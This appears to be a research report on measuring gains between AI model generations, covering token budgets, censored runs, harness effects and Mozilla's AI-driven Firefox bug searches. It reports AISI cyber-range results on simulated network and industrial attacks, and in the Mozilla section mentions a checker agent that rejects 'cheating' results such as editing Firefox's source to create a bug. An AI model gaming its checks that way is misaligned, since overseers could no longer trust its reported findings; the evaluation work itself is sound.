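A capability curve plots performance against the compute spent per task. McFadyen and colleagues build it by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The curve's height at *t* tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then, so one set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget.

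The vertical distance between two curves is the usual gap in points at equal budgets. The horizontal distance shows how much extra effort the old model would need to match the new one. In the invented example, the new model reaches 50% with 1 million tokens. If the old model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of its budget, it needs about 2.9 million tokens to reach 50%, nearly three times as many. If the old model's curve levels off at 45%, it won't reach 50% at any budget.

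The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Steady gains therefore require exponentially more tokens. If a larger budget would still raise a model's score, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do in that setup.

Whether a curve has levelled off depends partly on the definition. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget and call growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because it was stuck, while the much stronger Mythos Preview seems to have levelled off because it had completed most of the steps. A limit on turns or time can also flatten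 the curve of a model that could still make progress.

A curve of score against tokens would be misleading if it compared tasks that used few tokens with tasks that used many, because harder tasks use more tokens and fail more often. Benchek and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised scores, but within any one budget, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens.

Estimating small-budget performance from long runs has a drawback too, because an agent may work differently when told that little of its budget remains. Benchek and colleagues' harness shows the model at every step how many tokens remain. They tested three models both with a visible cap of 5 million tokens and with no cap. All three scored slightly higher with the cap, and the researchers suggest that it pushes the model to commit to an answer. A curve taken from long runs may therefore understate how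 well a model would do if it were told it had a small budget.

### Runs that the budget cuts off

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three runs of one small model on the same number-theory problem, each capped at 4,096 tokens. One gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens, and another gave a wrong answer after 3,032. The third was still calculating at the cap, so nobody knows whether it would have been right. Statisticians call such a result censored, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

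Counting runs that exhaust the budget before finishing as failures is correct if the question is what the model can do within that budget. Leaving them out can mislead. Suppose one model finishes 40 of 100 tasks and gets 36 right, while another finishes 95 and gets 76 right. Among finished runs, the first model scores 90% and the second 80%, although the second solved more than twice as many tasks. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the right, wrong and unfinished runs at each budget.

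*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with token caps from 64 to 4,096. On school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS scored highest of the four at 4,096. On competition mathematics at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS had the highest score, while Qwen3 32B led on the problems all four models finished. These caps are tiny for agents, but rankings can change with the cap at any scale.

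Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that for 3% to 19% of problems, a model found the answer under a smaller cap but missed it under a larger one, even though it finished both times. They attribute this to overthinking, which is doubtful because their cap only cuts the text off. If a model produced the same output every time, an answer it finished under a smaller cap would be the same under a larger one. Outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting they used, so chance probably caused many of these misses.

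### Why a small cap can hide a newer model's gain

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, over 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb (thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's, billions for a week's) that is steeper than the power law, so neither is safe for planning a token budget.

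Suppose a benchmark has 60 short tasks, which take under 1 million tokens each, and 40 long ones, which take about 8 million each. Given enough tokens, the old model solves 45 short tasks and 4 long ones, and the new model solves 54 and 24. With a cap of 20 million tokens per task, the old model scores 49% and the new one 78%, a gain of 29 points. With a cap of 2 million, neither model can finish a long task, so the scores are 45% and 54%, a gain of 9 points.

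A small cap can also exaggerate a gain. If both models can solve the same tasks, but the old one needs 3 million tokens per task and the new one needs 1 million, then under a cap of 2 million the new model solves all of them and the old one solves none. Raising the cap to 3 million removes the difference. Which error is more likely depends on whether newer models mainly solve harder tasks or mainly use fewer tokens.

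### Three generations in one harness

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, designed an experiment that can answer this. They tested three successive releases from each of two families, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models ran in the same simple ReAct harness on five benchmarks, under two feedback conditions. In one, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct or how many points it had earned. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

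The budgets ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per run, counting input, output and reasoning. The harness used compaction and allowed up to 999 submissions, but stopped a run when the model kept repeating the same answer.

The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the full one. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, whose published limits vary, the gain is measured from the highest published limit. The last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

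| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per run | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

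McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual budgets. They found little gain on Terminal-Bench mostly because they raised its budget by only 37%. Scores on it were climbing almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the budget cap.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. That fits the idea that a small budget hides newer models' gains. But the test had only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by more than eight percentage points. The problems were also public, and some may have been in the newer models' training data.

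To find out what had improved, McFadyen and colleagues measured reach, reliability and efficiency separately. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes. The next table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest, on tasks of average difficulty. The cybersecurity row uses earlier AISI data on ten models, all with feedback.

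| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 points | +60.5 points | 32% fewer (not significant) |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +48.8 points | +21.8 points | 75% fewer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 points | +14.6 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 points | +22.3 points | 7% more (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +9.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) | 49% fewer |
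| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | +10.2 points | 19% fewer |

Reach grew on every benchmark, and on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the cybersecurity tasks it grew most among the harder problems. Token savings were less consistent, and remained so when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve. They made this check because newer models also solve harder tasks, which could make them seem less efficient than they are. FrontierMath had only four tasks that every model could solve, too few for the check.

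Reach and reliability overlap. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has only about a 26% chance of at least two successes in ten runs. At 30%, the chance is 85%. Some of the new reach may therefore be tasks that the older model could already solve occasionally. The columns also come from separate regressions, so their sum is not the total improvement.

The scoring was generous because it counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, but made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro.

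A model's score depends on how its tokens are divided among runs as well as on how many it gets. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs with the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from the split, and on FrontierMath three of the four newer ones did better with a single long run. An evaluator who divides the budget into many short runs will therefore tend to see a smaller gap between generations, even if both models get the same number of tokens.

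### Cyber ranges and time horizons

Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the range called The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau.

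Because the budget was fixed, extra tokens can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps. Even if Opus 4.6 gained the full 59% from ten times the tokens, it would complete fewer than six more steps, and the gap between the two models is eight. On the second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest of these models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an industrial range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

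AISI also estimates time horizons from its shorter cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability instead of METR's 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over the years. By this measure, the leading models' horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

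The measured speed of progress depends on the token budget, even when every model gets the same one. *More compute, more capability* reports that the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a quantity doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would have it doubling every 2.9 months.

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the estimated horizon of the most advanced models from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. An evaluator who raised the cap this much between two generations could mistake the effect for a year of model improvement.

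The highest estimates are uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI has written that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The higher estimates come from a statistical fit that accounts for runs cut off by the budget. The direction of the effect is better supported than the 60% figure, because other tests also show newer models gaining more from large budgets. In AISI's work with the security company Irregular, which limited runs to 1,000 turns instead of limiting tokens, models from November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little.

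### When the newer model does worse

Average scores hide the tasks on which a newer model does worse than its predecessor. AISI reports that these make up roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Chance could explain part of this. If two identical models each solve a task half the time and make five attempts, a given one will score lower than the other 38% of the time. AISI has not yet published the detailed analysis, so it isn't clear how many of the losses would recur if the tests were rerun.

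Some newer models do worse than their predecessors even when they use more tokens. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) ran three generations of Google's Gemini Flash on 120 tasks with the same harness and tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 796 million tokens but completed less than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which used 486 million. When both got a second trial with feedback, 3.8 fully completed 14 tasks and 3.7 completed 19. Matching the tokens they used, rather than the tokens they were allowed, would have required stopping 3.8 early, which would hardly have improved its results.

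In *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering work, three of four new models scored higher than their predecessors in the same harness. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus on a scale from 0 to 1. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved the most overall but got worse at programming graphics chips. A newer model with a higher average may still be worse at a particular kind of work, so a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work should compare scores on that kind of task.

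### One budget, a whole curve or each model's best?

Testing both models at a single matched budget is inexpensive to run and keeps results comparable over several years. It suits a company that will impose the same limit when it uses the model. Its weakness as a measure of progress is that someone has to choose the limit. A cap that was generous for 2024 models may prevent a 2026 model from showing most of what it can do, and raising the cap makes new results incomparable with earlier ones unless the evaluator reruns the old models.

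Plotting each model's performance across a range of budgets avoids that choice. The curves show whether the new model leads at every budget or only at large ones, and how much extra effort the old model would need to match it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range. The long runs are the main expense, and once they are done, results for smaller budgets cost almost nothing more. At a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and all cost less than $60, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats. If the logs record new input, cached input and output tokens separately, anyone can later redraw the curve in dollars using the prices at that time.

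Letting each model use its own best budget suits a safety evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded user could achieve, though the best budget is not always the largest. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at very small budgets, where few runs succeed, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

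Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a similar turning point in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but eventually starting afresh became a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions and keeping the best result beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, those leads correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

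But comparing the models at their best budgets doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because effort differs too. If the new model peaks at 50 million tokens and the old one at 5 million, the gap in scores also reflects a tenfold difference in token budget. Picking the best budget after seeing the scores also favours whichever model had a lucky run, so the evaluator should choose it on one set of tasks and test it on another. Curves of score against budget, plotted over a shared range, are better evidence that a gain comes from the model, and the evaluator can mark each model's best point on them.

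## Which harness makes the comparison fair?

An evaluator who has settled on a budget for two models still has to choose a harness. They can defensibly use one plain harness for both models, use the harness that suits each model best, or test each system as its users get it, but each choice answers a different question.

### Three standards of fairness

With a common harness, the evaluator changes only the model, so the results show what people would gain by making the same change. Nobody has to judge whether one model had better software, and later models can be added to the same series of results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude models' scores with mini-SWE-agent rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. If the harness stayed the same between those runs, new harness features can't explain the 24-point gain.

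The best argument for giving each model the harness that suits it is that a plain harness can hide much of what a model can do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness, while the best public harness known to use that model reached 62.2%. Safety evaluators need the second figure. The forecasters used simple-harness scores for a conservative estimate and best-harness scores to estimate the public frontier. They warned that in the best-harness scores, the harness almost always changes along with the model.

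The choice of "best" harness also needs a limit. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Picking the better harness for each task afterwards would have raised the score to 100%. Nobody could choose that well in advance, and part of the improvement comes from having more attempts.

Testing systems as shipped suits buyers and avoids configurations that nobody uses. Lewis argues that coding evaluations should test the model and harness as one system. This standard credits developers for fitting the model and harness to each other, but it can't show how much each contributed to a gain.

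Running both models in the same harness is the natural first step in finding the model's contribution, but that harness may suit one model better than the other.

### Models learn the habits of a harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open coding models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Developers had made each one by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further, on records of agents at work. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, which was trained on runs in the OpenHands harness, scored 49.7% there and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, mainly because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read.

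If we treat the original model as the old one and the fine-tuned model as the new one, the results show how much the choice of a common harness matters. The table gives the percentage-point gain from fine-tuning, calculated from the scores in *DCAS*.

| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
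| SERA-32B | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

An evaluator who used only OpenHands would conclude that all four training methods worked about equally well, but in mini-SWE-agent the best gain is more than four times the worst. Other differences in test conditions may explain part of this pattern, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from the models' developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other harnesses themselves.

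They blame fine-tuning for the drops because the original models' scores varied by fewer points between harnesses. But the original models also had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, losing nearly three-quarters of its solved tasks, while SERA-32B lost about half. The evidence that fine-tuning caused a drop is strongest for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the original model had scored 18.4%.

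Commercial models have habits too. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* that GPT models tend to edit code through a patch command with its own format. Grok 4.20 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate tools that did the same things. Line numbers helped most models read files but hindered Grok. The same prompt also affected models differently. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls helped them check their ideas against the code, but Gemini and Grok often responded with empty calls until they reached the number.

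### The same upgrade in five settings

A smaller harness isn't necessarily a more neutral one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose planning, tools and context management they could change separately. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model in a total of 176 settings. The sizes are not successive generations, but they show how a harness can change the measured gap between a weaker and a stronger model of the same family. These are some of the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

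| Setting | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 550B | Gain from 30B to 550B | Mistral 128B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128k-token window, all components | 25.2% | 65.8% | +40.6 | 68.6% |
| Same, without planning | 13.6% | 67.8% | +54.2 | 69.0% |
| Same, with planning but only shell commands | 10.2% | 69.4% | +59.2 | 45.4% |
| 32k-token window, all components | 21.2% | 55.6% | +34.4 | 63.8% |
| Same, without context management | 9.4% | 6.4% | −3.0 | 12.6% |

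In the last row, the largest Nemotron model scores below the smallest. Most runs in that setting filled the context window and stopped before the agent could finish, so a better model had little chance to score higher.

Planning mainly helped the weakest model. Without it, 69% of the 30B model's runs ended before the agent had edited any file, compared with 28% with planning. For the 550B and Mistral models, planning didn't significantly change scores but cut costs by about 30%, mostly by removing repeated checks after an edit.

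Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files also helped the weakest model, which kept trying to call them after Fan and colleagues removed them. The 550B model did better with only the shell, at about half the cost, because it combined several operations in one command. Mistral lost 23 points with only the shell, and a third of those runs ended without an edit. It went from leading the 550B model by 2.8 points with all the tools to trailing it by 24 with the shell alone.

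The shell-only setting also lacks some automatic checks that run after an edit, so the tools may not account for the whole effect. Task type matters too. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in the shell anyway, Mistral scored higher without the extra tools, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Harnesses built around one generation

A harness developed for the new model may handicap the old one with tools it never learned to use or instructions it can't follow. *ExpHarness* (2026) found that a small model did worse in a harness learned with a larger model than in one learned for the small model. An old harness may also hold back a new model by forcing it through steps it doesn't need or filling its context with advice written for a weaker model.

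Harness tuning can also shrink a gap without harming either model. *StarHarness* used an automatic search with GPT-5.4 to develop a harness, then froze it and tried other models in it. On ITBench, a set of IT operations tasks, *StarHarness* (2026) reports these scores:

| | Baseline harness | Harness developed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 78.7% |

The newer model leads by 10.8 points in the baseline harness and by 3.7 in the developed one. A company that changed the model and the harness together could announce a gain of 38.7 points. The model accounts for about 28% of that gain if it is changed first, and about 10% if the harness is changed first.

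The harness may have provided help that GPT-5.5 needed less, or the remaining tasks may have been hard for every model. Either explanation is more likely than a search that favoured GPT-5.4, because two other models gained more than GPT-5.4 did, and the small GPT-5.4-mini finished above both at 79.4%.

*Harness^2* (2026) reports transfers that are just as uneven. A harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised coding scores by only 0.3 points for its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, but by 17.3 points for GLM-5. On office tasks, it raised the successor's score by 6.4 points. Developers therefore can't assume that a harness improvement carries over to the next generation, even within one model family and one product.

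*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates a harness's ceiling, the best result it allows, from its mismatch, the loss from a particular model's poor choices in it. A small Qwen model scored between 47.9% and 64.1% in five coding harnesses. mini-SWE-agent had a higher estimated ceiling than the Pi harness but also a larger mismatch. The Qwen model still scored higher in mini-SWE-agent, though with a wide margin of error. A good common harness would have a high ceiling and about the same mismatch for both models, and a simple harness can lack either.

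Some developers try to prevent mismatch through training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in many small harnesses, because a model trained in only one may learn methods that depend on that harness. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report (2026) says the model performs robustly in several harnesses and attributes this to varied training data. Liu and Han's results largely agree, apart from one large gap on their hardest tasks.

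Training on a variety of harnesses doesn't guarantee that a model will do well in all of them, though. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found modest gains in the harnesses used for training and no consistent advantage in one left out of training. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 had also trained on several formats, yet it scored 50.8% in Claude Code and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

### One harness with small adapters

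Gupta and colleagues' Simple Strands Agent, from Amazon's cloud division, is a compromise: it uses the same loop, feedback and grading for every model, but small adapters give each model family the editing format and prompt style that suit it. The harness reports exactly what each command did and rejects an edit if the text to be replaced appears in more than one place.

Model developers had published 66 scores for these models on four coding benchmarks. In 44 cases, the published score fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the simple harness's result. The simple harness did better in 17 cases and worse in five. Four of those five were on SWE-Bench Pro, whose public version lets agents find later changes to the code, which can inflate a model's score by up to 6.9 points.

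So most published scores don't depend on an elaborate commercial harness, but some of the intervals are wide. Gupta and colleagues made 445 attempts per model on Terminal-Bench. For a model that solves half the tasks, the interval from that many independent attempts spans about nine points, so an advantage of a few points for the developer's own harness could easily go unnoticed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* estimates that advantage at 2% to 4%, though from published scores rather than a controlled test.

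This design is probably the best single choice for comparing a model with its predecessor. Two generations of one family can often share an adapter, which keeps the harness fixed. If they need different adapters, the evaluator can report the scores with both, which also shows how much the adapter matters.

### Equal elicitation

An evaluator who wants to test each model at its best also has to match the tuning work. Equal elicitation means giving both models the same tuning time and budget for trial runs, on tasks separate from the final test.

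Much of the method can come from the AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol, in which researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning, and report failed ideas as well as successful ones. The International Network advises evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. A fair comparison of model generations also requires spending equal time on each model.

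Suppose two engineers have 40 hours for each model. They set aside 100 tasks for tuning and 200 for testing, and start both models in the same plain harness. Each engineer spends 20 hours on each model. One starts with the old model and the other with the new one, so that lessons from tuning one model don't always benefit the other. They may fix tool formats, rewrite prompts or change the context management. When the time is up, they freeze both harnesses and run the 200 test tasks.

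The separate tasks matter because tuning easily produces gains that don't carry over to other tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined automatically tuned harnesses and found that much of the gain came from overfitting to the tuning tasks or from extra computation. Choosing the final harness on a separate set of tasks raised the average test score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.8 points on a mathematics benchmark.

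*TransHarness* (2026) tested such harnesses on a benchmark they had not been tuned for. A harness from one search method gained 12.7 points from tasks it newly solved but lost 16.8 from tasks it newly failed. If the engineers had tuned a harness only for the new model and tested it on the tuning tasks, they would have credited the model with an improvement that disappears on other tasks.

Spending equal hours on each model's harness may still leave one better tuned than the other. Published prompts and common tools reflect years of experience with older models, so the old model may start ahead even in a "plain" harness. One model may also need a single fix while the other needs many. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much more a model would solve with further engineering. Recording both models' scores after,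 say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours would help show this. If the new model is still improving at 40 hours and the old one stopped at 10, the final gap probably underestimates the new model's advantage.

### When training absorbs the harness

Developers often train a new model to do what an older harness made its predecessor do, such as writing a plan before editing code. Thangarajah and colleagues created a small, complete example of this with Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code. They measured the model with and without a separate planning step, then fine-tuned it on the planning phases of 576 successful runs and measured it again.

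| | No planning step | With planning step |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 53.8% | 53.2% |

The planning step added 5.4 points to the old weights and nothing to the new ones. Fine-tuning adds 11 points when measured without the planning step, but only 5 with it. The interaction is −6 because the new weights now provide what the planning step used to.

If "model" means the weights, the gain belongs to the model, because the new weights score higher in the same harness with no planning step. Engineers first had the idea while building harnesses, but that doesn't change what a customer gets by swapping the weights. *Training with Harnesses* (2026), in which a harness helps train a model that later runs without it, makes the same distinction based on what remains after training.

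But an improvement in the model's weights may still depend on a particular harness. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a second version on both the planning and the repair work. When run without a planning step, it gained 10 points in Claude Code, where the training runs had taken place, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They conclude that the model learned a planning skill that carries over to other harnesses. The 1.6-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance in single runs. The training examples also taught the model what successful repairs look like, so planning may not explain the whole gain.

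Joint training ties a model more closely to its harness. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained a small model while other models wrote advice for particular tasks and revised its tools. This method beat ordinary training in a fixed harness by 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The gains from the advice remained when the researchers removed it for the test, so they come from the weights. Removing the revised tools lowered the score by up to 7.7 points, so that part of the gain comes from the model and tools together.

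*CoTrace* (2026) tested two jointly trained versions of a model, which solved 10 and 12 more tasks than the original in the training setup. Almost none of that gain remained on Terminal-Bench in the baseline harness, where the original solved 18.7 of 89 tasks on average, one trained version solved 18.3, and the other solved about one more than the original. The benchmark changed along with the harness, so the change of harness may not explain the whole loss.

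It is uncertain how much of a harness's work a model can absorb. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that for strong models in machine-learning work, hand-designed search and planning structures often added little or did harm. It suggests, on indirect evidence, that training inside coding agents has replaced these structures. By contrast, in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained on records of a harness's actions did not match its performance, even with more data and longer training. A harness that calls a model many times may carry out procedures that are too complex for a model of that size to learn.

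### When a model writes its own harness

In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model with fixed weights studies its failed runs, proposes small changes to its own harness, and keeps those that pass a test on separate tasks. *Meta-Harness* (2026) similarly uses a coding agent to search for better harness code. If a new model writes a better harness than its predecessor did and then scores higher in it, one could argue that the entire gain should be credited to the model.

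However, other models can use the same code. *MemoHarness* (2026) searched for a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score on Terminal-Bench rose by 8.4 points. Six other models improved by 3.8 to 23.3 points with the same harness and no further search. A harness is ordinary software, so someone who keeps the old model may be able to copy it.

Writing a harness and working in one are therefore two abilities, and an evaluator can cross them. With invented scores:

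| | Harness written by the old model | Harness written by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model does the tasks | 46% | 54% |
| New model does the tasks | 60% | 68% |

The new system beats the old one by 22 points. Of these, 14 come from the new model doing the tasks better and 8 from the better harness it wrote. Both gains reflect the new model's ability, but only the 14-point gain requires running it on every task. A firm could use the new model once to write the harness, then keep running the cheaper old model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies this arrangement, in which a strong model builds the harness and a weaker one uses it.

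When the model writes the code also matters. If it builds a helper program during a task, within its budget, the program is part of its performance on that task, and the tokens count as effort. If it spends days beforehand testing versions on practice tasks, that is tuning. Under equal elicitation, the old model then gets the same practice tasks and the same budget to write its own harness.

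## How much of the jump from 22 to 271 Firefox vulnerabilities came from the model?

According to published accounts, the searches that found 22 and 271 vulnerabilities differed in model, harness, effort, coverage and workflow. Nobody has published results for the old model with the new setup or the new model with the old setup, so outsiders can't calculate the model's share of the gain. But a short formula shows how much the other changes could matter.

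### Two searches of the same browser

Anthropic's researchers ran the first search, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They first asked Claude to reproduce known vulnerabilities in older versions of Firefox. Opus 4.6 reproduced many of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the team looked for new ones in the current version. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs that websites send, because it handles untrusted code and they could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser.

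Opus 4.6 reported its first memory error after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced the error on a separate virtual machine, two more confirmed it, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a proposed fix. Meanwhile, the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one. In total, the team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports, which included the 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those vulnerabilities high severity.

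Mozilla ran the second search itself. After fixing the first bugs Anthropic reported, its engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing software, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They started with small experiments on Opus 4.6, watched the runs in a terminal, and adjusted the prompts and logic. Once this worked well, they ran many jobs in parallel on separate virtual machines, each searching one file for bugs. When Mozilla got access to an early version of Mythos Preview, it could put the model into a system it had already debugged with Opus 4.6.

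*How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes the system based on an interview with Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead. A language model first scores each file on how likely it is to contain a memory error and on how easily a web page can reach the code. Mozilla combines these scores with records of earlier runs, such as whether a file has already had a lot of attention or mostly produces duplicates.

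The main agent then gets one file and is told that the file contains a security bug. It writes a test page, opens it in a version of Firefox that detects memory errors, and tries again if nothing happens. It found one 15-year-old bug on the fourteenth try. A second agent rejects results that depend on cheating, such as changing Firefox's source code to create the bug. Another agent proposes a fix, and engineers review it. Vo's account dates from June, and it's unclear how many of these parts existed when Mozilla ran the search for Firefox 150.

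| | Search with Opus 4.6 | Search with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Length | Two weeks | Not published |
| Harness | Anthropic's, with automatic checks on the agent's results; full details not published | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing software and tuned with Opus 4.6 |
| Files searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, starting with the JavaScript engine | Number not published |
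| Passes over each file | Not published | Not published |
| Tokens and cost of the search | Not published | Not published |
| Checking | By hand at first, then bulk reports that Mozilla sorted | Automatic crash test, then Mozilla's engineers |
| People | Five named authors; hours not published | Over 100 people contributed code; hours not published |
| Findings before final sorting | 112 reports | Not published |
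| Final count | 22 vulnerabilities | 271 vulnerabilities |

The $4,000 that Ben Asher and colleagues mention paid for a separate test of whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the bugs, not for the search.

Coverage probably grew a lot. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, the browser has tens of thousands of files. If that means at least 20,000, Anthropic's team searched no more than 30% of them. Mozilla may have searched all the rest or only the riskiest few thousand.

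The counts of 22 and 271 do not come from a matched comparison. Both searches examined Firefox, although its code changed between them, and Mozilla judged the severity of the results both times. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tried to hold other conditions constant.

### Where April's 423 fixes came from

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It has published this breakdown of the April total, with the last 111 internal finds divided only into rough thirds:

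| Source of the bug | Fixes in April | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mozilla's pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 | 9% |
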